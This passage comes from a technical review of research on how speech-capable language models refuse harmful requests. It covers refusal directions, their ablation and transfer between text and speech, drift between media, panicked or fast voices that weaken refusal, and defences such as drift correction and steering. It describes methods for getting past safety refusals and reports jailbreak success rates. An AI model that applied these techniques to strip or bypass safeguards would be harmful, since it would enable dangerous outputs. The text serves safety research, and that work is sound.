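In the example, the text direction works exactly as well in speech as the speech direction, because the part it fails to remove has no effect on refusal, but the speech direction is only 58% as effective in text as the text direction. The measured values of 99% and 73% show the same asymmetry, though a model with thousands of dimensions won't match the example exactly. The speech direction may therefore contain the part of the text direction that matters for refusal, plus something specific to sound or to the recordings. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a parallel in text, where distinct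 directions are similarly effective.

Foo and Lee ran two further checks at layer 16. Adding the speech direction to the activations of harmless requests raised those requests' margin by 7.24, so the direction can promote refusal as well as being needed for it. They also removed the direction from harmful requests and then added each request's original projection back, as a single number, at all positions. This restored 95% of the lost margin. Some recovery was almost guaranteed because the step mostly undoes the removal at the last position, but the check also shows that the individual values at the other positions hardly matter.

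Every recording is a verbatim reading of a written prompt, so the speech and text share wording as well as meaning. To test whether the wording explained the transfer, Foo and Lee reworded some of the harmful requests, kept the versions that preserved the intent with little overlap in words, and fitted the direction on separate prompts. The effect on the 47 paraphrased recordings was 75% of that for the original wording, so shared wording can't be the whole explanation.

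They do not rule out that the model turns speech into an internal transcript and then refuses based on that transcript. Some speech models do form such transcripts. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a speech model built on Llama-3.2 recovered over 80% of the spoken words, counting a word as recovered if it was among ten candidates. The model had not been trained to transcribe. Billa also found transcript words in Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio.

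An internal transcript would help explain how refusals learned from text reach speech, since the later layers would receive something close to a typed request. The transfer would still be real, but clean speech would be the easiest case, because the model has little trouble recognising the words in a clear synthetic voice.

### How much of the effect is about harm

The figure of −7.10 depends heavily on the templated harmless requests. When Foo and Lee replaced them with naturally worded ones from XSTest, a collection designed to reveal needless refusals, the effect at layer 16 shrank to −1.79. In magnitude, that is below 3.55, their threshold for including a layer in the important band. Much of the original effect may therefore come from how the prompts were phrased. With the natural prompts, the effect at layer 16 was still much larger than at layer 8, where it was only −0.03.

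Another control makes the smaller figure harder to interpret. Foo and Lee split harmless prompts into two groups, fitted a direction to the difference between the groups and removed it. Across eight such splits, the margin changed by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most. The effect of −1.79 is much larger than that average, but removing one direction unrelated to harm had a slightly larger effect. Foo and Lee call this check ambiguous.

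Removing the direction also affects harmless requests, though less than unsafe ones. In two other synthetic voices, it lowered the margin by 2.86 and 2.93 on safe XSTest prompts, compared with 6.75 and 7.58 on the corresponding unsafe ones.

The weak-link explanation only requires the direction to influence refusal, even if it also represents things other than harm, and both removing and adding it changed the margin. The transfer from text to speech is harder to assess because Foo and Lee measured it with the templated prompts. If both directions partly encode the difference between a template and a natural request, some of the 99% could come from phrasing. The paraphrase test doesn't settle this, because it changed the wording of harmful requests but still used a direction derived from a contrast with templates. Repeating the transfer test with natural prompts on both sides would show how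 much of the transfer concerns refusing harmful requests.

### Five models, and what they go on to write

Foo and Lee repeated the search on four other models. Audio Flamingo 3 shares its 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 backbone with the main model, Voxtral-Mini-3B uses a Ministral backbone, and Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio use Llama-3.1. In every model, the largest effects came from the middle or later layers of the backbone. The table shows how often each model refused harmful speech before any removal, the effect at one of those layers, and the share of refusals that became harmful answers after the removal.

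| Model | Harmful speech refused | Starting margin | Change after removal | Refusals turned into harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

Voxtral and Audio Flamingo 3 refused fewer than 70% of the harmful requests, the minimum Foo and Lee had set in advance. They also fitted and tested Audio Flamingo 3's direction on the same 41 refused prompts, so its effect isn't comparable with the others. The audio interfaces again mattered far less than the backbone. Removing a direction at the interface changed the margin by −0.004 in Voxtral, +0.40 in Ultravox and −0.07 in DeSTA2.5-Audio.

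The share of harmful answers varied far more than the change in the margin did, and the starting margins offer a partial explanation. Subtracting the change from the starting margin would leave compliance openers favored in Qwen2.5-Omni (−0.25) and Voxtral (−1.48), but refusal openers still favored in Ultravox (5.43) and DeSTA2.5-Audio (2.15). Foo and Lee warn that the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs, so these results are only a rough guide.

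The margin also covers only the first word, and a model can begin with "Sure" and then give safe advice. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin agreed with the judges 97% of the time when the margin was above 3 or below -3, but only 70% of the time for outputs after the removal, when most margins were close to zero. Foo and Lee did not repeat this check on the other models. A change in the margin is therefore good evidence about the model's tendency to refuse, but weaker evidence about its full response.

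Foo and Lee excluded a sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, before looking for the direction because it refused almost nothing. This was reasonable, since researchers can't locate the cause of refusals that don't occur, but it means the results describe models that already refuse spoken requests fairly often. In LLaMA-Omni, clean speech might not reach the refusal mechanism at all.

### A text backbone that never changed

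*DeSTA2.5-Audio* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) most directly tests whether refusals learned from text are enough for speech. Lu, Chen and colleagues froze the audio encoder and the text backbone, and trained only the adapter between them. They gave the backbone a written description of each recording, including the words and labels such as the speaker's emotion or speed, and saved its answer. They then trained the adapter to make the backbone give the same answer to the recording itself.

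The backbone can therefore only have learned to refuse from text, yet the model refused 87% of the harmful spoken requests. The version that Foo and Lee tested also passes a transcript of the recording to the backbone, so the refusals could depend on the transcript alone. This would also explain why removing a direction from the adapter's output had almost no effect. The result shows that an unchanged text backbone can refuse a spoken request, but not that the sound features alone trigger the refusal. Lu and colleagues describe the transcript as optional, so researchers could train and test a version without it.

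The same design could help test altered delivery. If a calm and a panicked recording had the same transcript but produced different refusal rates, the difference would have to come from the adapter's output.

### Whole requests and requests split across media

The study by Wang and colleagues also compared text and speech in Qwen2.5-Omni. They produced 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 500 harmless ones as text, speech, images and video. For each medium, they computed a refusal vector the same way as the refusal direction but without scaling it to length 1, so its length indicates how far apart the harmful and harmless requests are.

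The vector for speech was nearly the same as the one for text, with a cosine similarity of 0.974 and a length ratio of 1.007. Images were the next closest to text, with a cosine of 0.941 and a ratio of 0.948, followed by video at 0.896 and 0.853.

The similarity to the text vector weakened when a request was split between media. For example, the typed part might ask how to make the thing named in a recording that contained only the name, so the model had to combine the two to detect the harm. For requests that combined text with an image, speech or video, the cosines fell to between 0.73 and 0.86, and the vectors' lengths fell to between 0.45 and 0.72 of the text vector's.

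Both changes weaken the signal along the text direction. If v is the vector for some medium and v_text the one for text, then the part of v that lies along v_text, as a fraction of v_text's length, is

(|v| / |v_text|) × cos(v, v_text)

For whole spoken requests, relative length times cosine is 1.007 × 0.974 = 0.98. A vector with half the length and a cosine of 0.8 would give 0.40. Wang and colleagues attribute 88.3% of the variation to length and 9.8% to direction, so the split requests mainly produced a weaker version of the same signal. The model refused more than 90% of whole requests in any single medium, but 83.7% of requests split between text and speech in the tests before their steering experiment.

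A shorter vector means that the harmful and harmless averages are closer together, but it doesn't show which of them moved. Splitting a request also makes it harder to understand in any medium. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this concern and reply that a model built to combine media should be able to recognise harm spread across them. That is a good reason to care about the failure, but it doesn't show what caused it. A request split between two typed messages would be a useful control. Without it, the weaker signal can't be attributed to speech, particularly since whole spoken requests produced a vector of full length.

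Steering confirmed that the text vector affects inputs containing speech. Adding a small amount of it in layers 15 to 17 raised the refusal rate for harmful requests split between text and speech from 83.7% to 95.8%, while the answer rate for harmless ones fell only from 98.3% to 97.0%. At five times that strength, the model refused 99.9% of the harmful requests but answered only 41.6% of the harmless ones.

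### Why one study finds a cosine of 0.974 and the other 0.76

Both studies compared text and speech in Qwen2.5-Omni, and most of their harmful requests came from AdvBench. The difference in scaling can't affect cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, but the choice of harmless requests could. Foo and Lee matched each harmless request to a harmful one on the same subject, while Wang and colleagues report no such matching.

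To see why matching might lower the cosine, suppose that each medium's vector is the sum of a shared part s and a part n specific to that medium. If the specific parts have equal length and are at right angles to each other and to s, then

cos = |s|² / (|s|² + |n|²)

A cosine of 0.974 means that the medium-specific part, n, is about 0.16 times as long as the shared part, s, and a cosine of 0.76 means that it is about 0.56 times as long. Medium-specific parts of the same length would therefore produce both cosines if the shared part were about three and a half times as long in the study that found 0.974. Malware and cooking recipes differ in subject as well as harm, and the difference in subject adds to the shared part because it appears in both text and speech. Matching the subjects removes that difference, so the medium-specific parts lower the cosine more.

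Foo and Lee's templates should instead raise the cosine, because the difference in phrasing also appears in both media. So the harmless requests may not explain the whole gap. The studies also used different synthetic voices, and their measurements may come from different places in the model. Foo and Lee compared the directions at layer 16, at the last position of the prompt. Wang and colleagues do not state the layer for their cosine, and their definition does not specify a position.

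The cosine in either study thus depends on the model, the prompts, the voice and where it was measured. Computing both contrasts on the same recordings, layer by layer, would show which of these matters most. The disagreement has little effect on the main point, because Foo and Lee found in their removal experiment that the text direction worked in speech even at a cosine of 0.76.

### Contrary evidence from Qwen2-Audio

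In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic, concluding that speech activations are unsuitable for steering a model towards safety. When they computed steering vectors from spoken requests in Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio and added them to the models' activations as a defence, the models gave more harmful answers than before. They derive their own defence from written refusals instead.

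One of their two vectors pointed from the harmful average to the harmless one, which is the opposite of the refusal direction. If that direction works as Arditi and colleagues describe, adding the vector should make a harmful request register as more harmless in the later layers and lower the refusal rate. Its failure is therefore at least as much evidence for a refusal direction in speech as against one.

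The other vector is a more serious problem. It pointed from harmful requests the model had answered toward those it had refused, so adding it should have strengthened refusal. Differences between the models may explain why it didn't, since Foo and Lee tested neither Qwen2-Audio nor Kimi-Audio. The vector may also have been noisy, because Lin and colleagues had only 100 harmful requests to divide into the two groups.

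One proposed explanation is that speech steering failed because harmful and harmless spoken requests are far apart in the early layers and remain so, while written ones overlap at first and separate later. The evidence is a t-SNE plot, which can't establish how far apart the groups are. A model could also separate the groups early and still use a refusal direction in later layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, harmful and harmless speech were almost perfectly separable at layer 8, and the refusal direction at layer 16 still controlled the margin.

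### The room left for altered delivery

These experiments strongly suggest that clean speech reaches the text backbone's refusal mechanism in Qwen2.5-Omni. Clean speech produced a refusal vector as long as the one for text, and removing the text direction weakened refusals of speech. The evidence is less complete for the other models, because Foo and Lee did not test whether the text direction transfers to speech in them.

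Nobody has applied the same layer-by-layer test to Qwen2-Audio, the model whose behavior most needs explaining. In Qian and Li's experiment, it gave far more harmful answers to panicked speech, but it refused neutral recordings as reliably as typed requests. Its link between clean speech and the refusal direction is therefore probably not simply weak. Qian and Li also report lower projections on a refusal direction for altered deliveries, but they treat this result as exploratory.

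Even when a refusal direction is shared, some inputs may not project strongly onto it. In translation experiments by Wang and colleagues, another unrelated team, the text model Gemma-2-9B complied with 57% of harmful requests in Yoruba, and removing the direction computed from English raised this to 87%. The English direction therefore caused some refusals in Yoruba, but it prevented only a minority of harmful answers. In several models, the internal representations of harmful requests that got past refusal lay between those of refused requests and those of harmless ones.

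Altered delivery could have a similar effect by moving requests part of the way towards the harmless average. The high average margin for clean speech in Qwen2.5-Omni suggests that the model would still refuse most requests after some movement of this kind, but not those with margins closest to zero. This would match Qian and Li's experiment, in which different deliveries broke refusal on largely the same requests.

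Foo and Lee's method could test this directly. Researchers would record each request's projection onto the refusal direction in the calm voice, insert that value while the model processes the panicked recording, and check whether the model refuses again. They would need to repeat the test with a random direction and with harmless requests. If the calm value restored refusals only for harmful requests, the panicked voice would have prevented them by lowering the projection. If it restored no refusals, the cause would have to be elsewhere in the model.

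## How displacement from text weakens refusal

Even if speech and text share a refusal direction, that direction may work less well for speech. Guo and colleagues argue that a harmful request in another medium produces activations displaced from those of its written version, and that the larger the displacement, the less clearly the refusal direction separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers. They tested this on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B, which all accept text, images, audio and video.

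At every layer they computed two directions from h, the activation at the last position of the input. For the refusal direction, they ran the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench as text and took

r = average h of refused requests − average h of answered requests

For the drift direction, they used *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which presents 972 harmful requests in 24 formats, including speech, images, video and combinations of these. They took 472 of the requests and averaged the change from the written version to the others:

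g_raw = average of [h(request in another medium) − h(same request as text)]

Part of this average shift may run along r, so they removed the overlap:

g = g_raw − [(g_raw·r) / |r|²] r

For example, if r = (2, 0) and g_raw = (−1, 3), the overlap is (−1, 0) and g = (0, 3). The overlap points opposite to r, so it directly reduces the refusal projection, which is the simplest way for a new medium to weaken refusal. Guo and colleagues set the overlap aside and study g, which is at right angles to r.

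The refusal direction may be noisy, because safety-trained models answer few AdvBench requests. In Roh and colleagues' spoken test, Qwen2.5-Omni gave a harmful answer to only one of the 520 requests. If the models in this study answered similarly few in text, the second average in r is taken over only a few requests.

### Separation as drift grows

Each harmful request now has two coordinates, its refusal projection h·r and its drift h·g. Guo and colleagues slid a window along the drift coordinate and measured how well the refusal projection separated refused from answered requests within it. Their measure is the silhouette coefficient. For one request, let a be its average distance from the others in its own group and b its average distance from the other group. Its score is

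(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the coefficient is the average over all requests, between −1 and 1. If two refused requests have projections of 8 and 10 and two answered ones have 2 and 4, the coefficient is 0.66. If the refused ones have 5 and 7 and the answered ones 4 and 6, it is −0.25.

In all three models, the coefficient fell and the attack success rate rose as drift increased. However, Guo and colleagues found that each medium occupies its own range of drift, with images the furthest from text in the model they plotted, so an increase in drift is partly a change of medium. Images could draw more harmful answers than speech for other reasons, such as harder-to-read requests or different training. A curve computed from speech alone would show whether the model is more likely to answer recordings that are further displaced from text.

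### Subtracting the drift

To test whether drift causes the failures, Guo and colleagues subtracted it while the model processed the input:

h′ = h − λg

The strength λ sets how much of the average shift is subtracted at each layer. Each subtraction carries through to later layers, so even a λ of 0.2 can have a large cumulative effect. Harmful answers generally became rarer as λ increased.

The subtraction doesn't change the refusal projection at the layer where it happens, because g·r = 0 and so h′·r = h·r. The result is the reverse of the earlier example, where a large shift at right angles left refusal intact, but that example had only one layer. In a real model, the next layer processes the whole activation, and how it processes the refusal component can depend on the rest of the vector.

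One way this can happen is through normalisation, since transformer layers typically rescale an activation before processing it. Suppose the first coordinate is the refusal component, the second is drift, and a spoken request is at (3, 4). Its length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the drift before rescaling gives (3, 0), which becomes (1, 0). The refusal component starts at 3 in both cases, but the next layer receives 0.6 with the drift and 1 without it. Drift makes up a smaller share of a real activation, so the effect of normalisation alone would be weaker. Guo and colleagues do not identify which mechanism is responsible.

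They did measure the later effect. They applied a weak correction (λ = 0.1) to the earlier layers and computed the change in the refusal projection further on:

S = (h_corrected·r − h_original·r) / |r|

In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, S grew in the middle and late layers for harmful requests, and grew most for those the model had originally answered. S changed little for harmless requests. Guo and colleagues call this self-rectification and conclude that the model recovers its ability to recognise harm.

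The later projection could also rise because of the subtraction itself, without any recovery by the model. Each layer has its own refusal direction, and g is at right angles only to the one at its own layer. If the g subtracted at layer 20 points partly against r at layer 21, subtracting it directly raises the projection there. This wouldn't easily explain why harmful requests respond more than harmless ones, since the subtraction is the same for both. Removing g's overlap with the refusal directions of all later layers would settle the question. Guo and colleagues also don't report subtracting a random direction of the same size, which would be the best control for telling whether the correction undoes drift or merely disturbs the model.

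Correcting too strongly makes the model worse at ordinary tasks, presumably because g also carries information the model needs to interpret sounds and images. Guo and colleagues therefore use S to choose between two strengths for each input. For audio-text inputs to Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the strengths are 0.20 and −0.10, and the negative value adds drift.

The adaptive method scored 66.8% on an audio-understanding test, compared with 66.0% for the unmodified model. An existing method, ShiftDC, removes the part of the shift along r, which Guo and colleagues leave alone. It cut harmful answers to speech to 1.0%, but the audio score fell to 3.2%. On Qwen3-Omni, ShiftDC halved harmful answers to speech, from 20.8% to 10.4%, and the audio score fell moderately, from 77.6% to 71.2%. Direct loss of projection onto r may therefore matter as well as drift at right angles to r.

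### Results on speech

The table shows attack success rates for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B without a defence, with adaptive drift correction, and after two kinds of safety training on images and text. AudioJailBench is a separate collection of spoken jailbreak prompts that was not used to estimate the drift.

| Test | No defence | Drift correction | Fine-tuning on safe answers | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
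| Speech | 56.6% | 8.9% | 37.4% | 45.8% |
| Speech with text | 48.8% | 25.8% | 21.0% | 35.2% |
| Images | 82.1% | 17.1% | 34.1% | 63.2% |
| AudioJailBench | 49.6% | 17.0% | 20.8% | 31.8% |

Drift correction reduced harmful answers to speech far more than either kind of training did. But on AudioJailBench it beat fine-tuning by only 3.8 points, and fine-tuning did slightly better when the input combined speech with text. With about 500 requests per test, differences this small could be due to chance.

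Correction also reduced harmful answers to speech in the other two models, from 57.6% to 14.2% in MiniCPM-o and from 20.8% to 8.8% in Qwen3-Omni. The MiniCPM-o results are hard to reconcile with the published settings. For audio-text inputs, the model's stronger correction is set to zero and its weaker one to −0.10. Guo and colleagues report that S assigns 99% of harmful audio-text inputs to the stronger setting, so nearly all of them should receive no correction. Yet the attack success rate for speech with text fell from 35.2% to 16.6%. Either the settings contain an error or something other than removing drift produced the improvement.

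### Missing data or drift

The results count against one version of the missing-data explanation, in which Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answered harmful spoken requests simply because it had never learned that they were harmful. Guo and colleagues changed no weights, so the model must already have been able to refuse most of the requests it answered. But a shortage of spoken refusals in training could still be why drift disrupts refusal.

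The comparison with image training can't show which of the two explanations is right, because neither training set contained speech. Each training run also used only 1,000 examples, in one case out of more than 100,000 available. Even on images, the fine-tuned model still gave harmful answers to 34.1% of requests. Drift correction needed no example answers, but it did need spoken data. It used hundreds of harmful requests in speech and other media, taken from the same benchmark as the main test.

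Image training lowered the rate for speech by 19 points. A refusal mechanism shared between media would predict this reduction, but a strict version of the missing-data explanation, in which each medium needs its own refusal examples, would not.

A fair comparison would require fine-tuning the model to refuse the same 472 requests in speech, then measuring drift and separation again. If the model refused more but the drift stayed the same size, training could restore refusal without removing the displacement. If the drift shrank as refusals increased, missing data and drift would seem to be parts of the same explanation.

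### Why so many spoken requests succeed

A rate of 56.6% is surprising given earlier results for the larger Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which refused every harmful recording in Foo and Lee's experiment before any intervention. Wang, Li and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Omni refused over 90% of whole spoken requests.

The choice of requests probably explains much of the gap. Both of those studies mainly used AdvBench, an old and widely used source of safety examples. Lin and colleagues converted several collections of requests to speech, using the same text-to-speech system and the same written instruction. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 2.9% of the AdvBench requests but to 51.6% of those from FigStep, a set of questions designed for attacks with images. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's rate on FigStep was 42.0%. Their automatic judge flagged some safe answers as harmful (in a sample of 500 answers, people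 considered 43 of the 226 it flagged to be safe), but too few to explain such a difference.

FigStep's questions are harder to refuse than AdvBench's even in text. Qwen2, a text model, gave harmful answers to 10.0% of FigStep's questions when they were typed, compared with 0.4% of AdvBench's. So speech isn't necessarily the cause of a high rate of harmful answers to spoken requests. Guo and colleagues' main results don't include a rate for the same requests as text, so they don't show how much of the 56.6% is due to the medium.

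Differences in scoring contribute less to the contrast. Guo and colleagues used *Omni-SafetyBench*'s method, which leaves out misunderstood requests and counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a success. Harmless general advice therefore counts as a success, which inflates the rate compared with studies that judge whether the answer is harmful. But the 90% and 100% results are also refusal rates, so the scoring rule can't explain most of the contrast with them.

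Model size may also matter. In Guo and colleagues' speech test, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Omni had a rate of 20.8%, well below the 3-billion-parameter model's. But Qwen3-Omni is also newer and was trained differently. Testing the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Omni on both sets of requests, each typed and spoken, would separate the effects of size, wording and medium.

### Steering vectors from speech and from text

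If media share a refusal direction, researchers should be able to estimate it from speech as well as from text. Guo and colleagues did so for every format in *Omni-SafetyBench* and found the directions highly similar, especially at the last layer. Lin and colleagues found contrary evidence when they tried to steer Qwen2-Audio with vectors from speech. On the spoken FigStep questions, adding the vector from harmful to harmless requests raised the model's attack success rate from 51.6% to 84.0%, and adding the vector from answered to refused requests raised it to 90.8%.

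The first vector points away from refusal and, as expected, raised the rate in five of the six models they steered this way. The second should have strengthened refusal but lowered the rate in only two models, Voxtral (from 34.0% to 26.8%) and the base version of Qwen2-Audio, which had no instruction training (from 62.8% to 46.4%). It raised the rate in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 42.0% to 52.3%, although Foo and Lee had increased the same model's refusal margin with a direction computed from speech.

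These two results don't directly contradict each other, because the experiments differed. Foo and Lee contrasted harmful with harmless requests, intervened at a single layer and measured only the scores for the first word. Lin and colleagues split only 100 harmful requests into answered and refused ones, added a tenth of the difference between the two groups as the model generated its answer, and judged the whole answer.

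Their own method, SARSteer, avoids the split. They kept each spoken request unchanged, appended the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that", and averaged the effect on the activations:

v = average of [h(spoken request with refusal sentence) − h(spoken request)]

To limit needless refusals, they removed from v the ten directions along which harmless requests varied most. Adding the remaining vector cut Qwen2-Audio's rate on FigStep from 51.6% to 10.8%. It also raised the model's score for refusing harmful questions while answering similar harmless ones from 70.2% to 80.0%, where 100% is perfect. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the FigStep rate fell less, from 42.0% to 31.2%.

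This shows that a text-derived push towards refusal works on spoken requests, but not that displacement caused refusal to fail on them, because the same push could offset a weakness with any other cause. Guo and colleagues obtained a similar result when they added their text-derived r to Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Harmful answers to speech fell from 56.6% to 1.6%, but accuracy on a test that combines images and audio also fell, from 32.4% to 15.0%.

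Lin and colleagues attribute the failure of speech vectors to a large gap between harmful and harmless speech. As evidence, they use centred kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity score Koduru and colleagues also used. Harmful questions and their similarly worded harmless counterparts scored 0.67 as text but only 0.06 as speech. However, CKA ignores differences between averages, so it can't show that two groups are far apart. The low score means that the harmful questions, when spoken, are not arranged in a similar pattern to their harmless counterparts. That could make any direction computed from a small sample of speech unreliable.

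### Similar representations, different answers

Bringing a model's representations of speech closer to those of text may not be enough to make it treat the two alike. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, gave four models the same reasoning questions as text and as speech. On one set of logic problems, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 72.7% correctly as text and 59.9% as speech. Its representations of speech and text were similar in the middle layers, as measured by CKA, but in the last six layers the model separated the right answer from its competitors differently for the two inputs.

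They measured that separation as the probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. For 233 questions that the model got right only as text, this margin was on average 0.14 higher for text. For 107 questions that it got right only as speech, the margin was 0.23 higher for speech. Grouping the questions by outcome made some difference almost inevitable, but the results show that similar middle layers did not guarantee the same answer.

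They also adjusted the speech activations to match the mean and spread of the text activations. At the input layer, this lowered accuracy on the logic problems from 62.3% to 46.8%. At the last layer, accuracy barely changed (61.2%). Removing the difference between speech and text can evidently remove information the model needs, much as Guo and colleagues found when λ was too large.

These results are consistent with the drift explanation. Because g is an average shift, speech activations can score high on CKA against text activations and still be far from them along g. The experiments also test reasoning, where an answer may depend on every word, whereas a model may need only the gist of a request to refuse it. But they do suggest that a drift correction should be judged by the model's answers, because closer activations alone are weak evidence that it worked.

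In Qwen2-Audio, by contrast, speech and text representations were only weakly aligned, with no clear band of similarity in the middle layers. A correction estimated in Qwen2.5-Omni may therefore have no counterpart in Qwen2-Audio, the model in which panic had the largest reported effect.

### From a change of medium to a change of voice

The drift direction g averages the shifts from text to images, speech, video and their combinations. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction may miss differences between media. It is even less informative about differences between voices, because they did not compare vocal deliveries. Calm and panicked recordings both differ from text because they are speech, but the extra shift caused by panic could run along g, against it or at right angles to it.

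The method would extend easily to voices. Researchers could average the change in the model's activations from calm to panicked recordings of the same requests, remove the part that lies along the refusal directions, and subtract the rest when the input is a panicked voice. This correction would need to outperform a random one of the same size without changing how the model responds to harmless panicked requests.

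The few results on altered sound in these studies don't suggest that every acoustic change weakens refusal. Lin and colleagues tried celebrity accents, a louder opening and laughter on Qwen2-Audio, with 50 recordings of each, and got two harmful answers in total, compared with one from 50 unedited recordings. The sample was too small to reveal anything but a large effect. When they added noise to the spoken FigStep questions, the model's rate of harmful answers fell from 51.6% to 27.2%, which they attribute partly to the speech being harder to understand.

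Changing how speech is delivered can even bring a model's answers closer to those it gives to text. Hsu and colleagues took 178 logic problems that Qwen2.5-Omni had solved as text but not as speech and played them 1.2 times faster. The model then solved 61 of them. Accuracy on the whole set rose by only 2.2 points, so the faster speech must also have caused new errors.

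## What altered delivery does to refusal activity inside the model

If the weak-link explanation is right, changing the voice but not the words should make the activation extend less far along the refusal direction. Qian and Li tested this in Qwen2-Audio, using 200 examples separate from their main experiment, and reported two measurements from layer 14 of the backbone.

Two measures describe refusal activity inside the model. The first is the cosine similarity between an activation and the "refusal centroid", the average activation for refusals. Emotional delivery lowered this similarity from 0.92 to 0.65, which widens the angle between the two from about 23 to 49 degrees. The second measure is the activation's projection onto the refusal direction.

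| Delivery | Projection | Difference from neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +0.42 | |
| Fast | −0.18 | −0.60 |
| Commanding (different speaker) | −0.24 | −0.66 |
| Panicked | −0.31 | −0.73 |

All three altered deliveries moved the projection the way the explanation predicts. Qian and Li give no projection for angry or whispered speech. They also don't report how much individual recordings varied, so it's unclear how much the projections for different voices overlap. Their figure can't show this because its layout is schematic and only the labelled projections come from data. They describe the analysis as exploratory and hypothesis-generating.

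### What the two measurements can show

Similarity to the centroid can fall without the refusal signal weakening. The centroid contains everything that refused requests have in common, including properties unrelated to refusal, such as a calm voice. In the earlier two-dimensional example, panic could move a request from (5, 3) to (2, 7) without changing its projection onto the refusal direction. If the harmful average, (5, 4), serves as the centroid, the same move lowers the similarity from 0.99 to 0.82. The drop from 0.92 to 0.65 shows that emotional speech moved the activations, but not that they moved away from refusal.

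The projection is more specific, but its change of sign means little because zero isn't necessarily the boundary between refusing and answering. In the same example, even the harmless average has a projection of 1.4. Interpreting −0.31 requires knowing the projections of harmless requests in a neutral voice, which the model normally answers. If those were also around −0.3, panic would have moved harmful requests all the way to the harmless level, but if they were around −2, it would have moved them only part of the way.

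A more serious uncertainty is how Qian and Li computed the direction. They cite Arditi and colleagues' method but do not say which recordings they used for the two averages. If they used both neutral and panicked recordings, the result could be partly circular.

Suppose a researcher sorted the 190 neutral and panicked recordings from the main experiment by whether they drew a harmful answer. Panicked speech would make up 38 of the 42 recordings that did (90%), but only 57 of the 148 that didn't (39%). If the researcher estimated a refusal direction by subtracting the first group's average activation from the second's, that direction would include about half of the average shift from neutral to panicked speech, with its sign reversed. Panicked recordings would then tend to have lower projections onto the direction even if the shift had nothing to do with refusal.

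Computing the direction from typed requests, or from neutral recordings alone, would avoid the problem. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a direction computed from text worked almost as well on speech as one computed from speech.

### Whether lower projections go with more harmful answers

Fast speech drew more harmful answers than the commanding voice (32 of 95 against 29), although its projection was higher. Under the weak-link explanation, a higher projection should have meant fewer harmful answers. But a difference of three requests could easily be chance. Even if every request that drew a harmful answer in the commanding voice also drew one in fast speech, the p-value would be 0.25. The commanding recordings also used a different speaker, which could have altered the projection, the answers or both.

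The three deliveries in the same voice fit much better. From neutral to fast speech, the projection fell by 0.60 and harmful answers rose by 28, or about 4.7 for every 0.1 drop. From fast to panicked speech, the projection fell by another 0.13 and harmful answers rose by six, as expected at that rate. On the same line, the commanding voice should have drawn about 35 harmful answers.

Three points are far too few to establish a linear relationship, especially since the projections and the answers come from different sets of examples. Measuring the projections for the two missing deliveries could test it. If the relationship holds, the projection should be about −0.24 for anger and −0.09 for whispering. If whispering had the lowest projection of all, the apparent fit would probably be a coincidence.

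Even a perfect match between averages would not show that the projection decides individual cases. In a panicked voice, 38 of the 95 requests drew a harmful answer and 57 did not. If the weak-link explanation is right, the 57 should have kept higher projections than the 38. If both groups had the same projections, the fall in projection would be a side effect of the voice, and something else would determine which requests draw harmful answers. Qian and Li do not report this comparison.

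It would also need a better outcome measure than harmful answers, because Qwen2-Audio often gives harmless advice instead of refusing. A voice could therefore weaken refusal without producing many more harmful answers. This might explain the result for the commanding voice, if the model replaced some refusals with general advice.

### Patching one attention head

Qian and Li changed the activations of a single attention head rather than only measuring them. Each layer has many heads working in parallel, and each head gathers information from other positions in the sequence and adds it to the current one. Patching replaces a head's activation in one run with a value from another run, to see whether the answer changes.

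To choose a head, they used 60% of the examples and gave each head two scores. They trained a probe to distinguish activations that went with harmful answers from those that went with refusals, and measured its AUROC. They also measured how much panic changed the head's average similarity to the refusal centroid. The ranking multiplied the two:

I = AUROC × |change in similarity between neutral and panicked speech|

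Head 11 in layer 14 came first with an AUROC of 0.81 and a change of 0.27, which gives a score of about 0.22.

The formula gives higher scores to heads that react strongly to panic, regardless of how much they contribute to refusal. A head whose probe performed at chance (an AUROC of 0.5) would still score 0.25 if its similarity changed by 0.5, enough to outrank head 11. Subtracting 0.5 from the AUROC before multiplying would give such a head a score of zero. Qian and Li acknowledge that the ranking only identifies candidates.

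The change of 0.27 equals the drop in similarity from 0.92 to 0.65, but Qian and Li do not say whether the two figures describe the same measurement. If they do, the drop comes from a head selected partly because its similarity dropped so much, so it would exaggerate the effect of emotion on a typical head.

They then patched the head on the remaining 40% of the examples. The different interventions can be written as

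a_patched = (1 − α) · a_emotional + α · a_benign

where α = 1 replaces the activation completely and α = 0.5 mixes the two equally. Full replacement made harmful answers less frequent, and the equal mixture had an intermediate effect. Random patches left the model's behaviour close to what it was without patching. Qian and Li describe these results in words only, without rates or the number of answers that changed.

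The graded effect and the random control make it less likely that patching simply disrupted the model. Testing on new examples also reduces the risk of selecting a head that looked important by chance. But the interpretation depends on where the "benign" activation came from, which Qian and Li do not explain. If it came from the same request in a neutral voice, the experiment partly reversed the effect of panic. If it came from a harmless request, patching may have removed information about what the speaker was asking for, leaving the model with less of a harmful request to answer.

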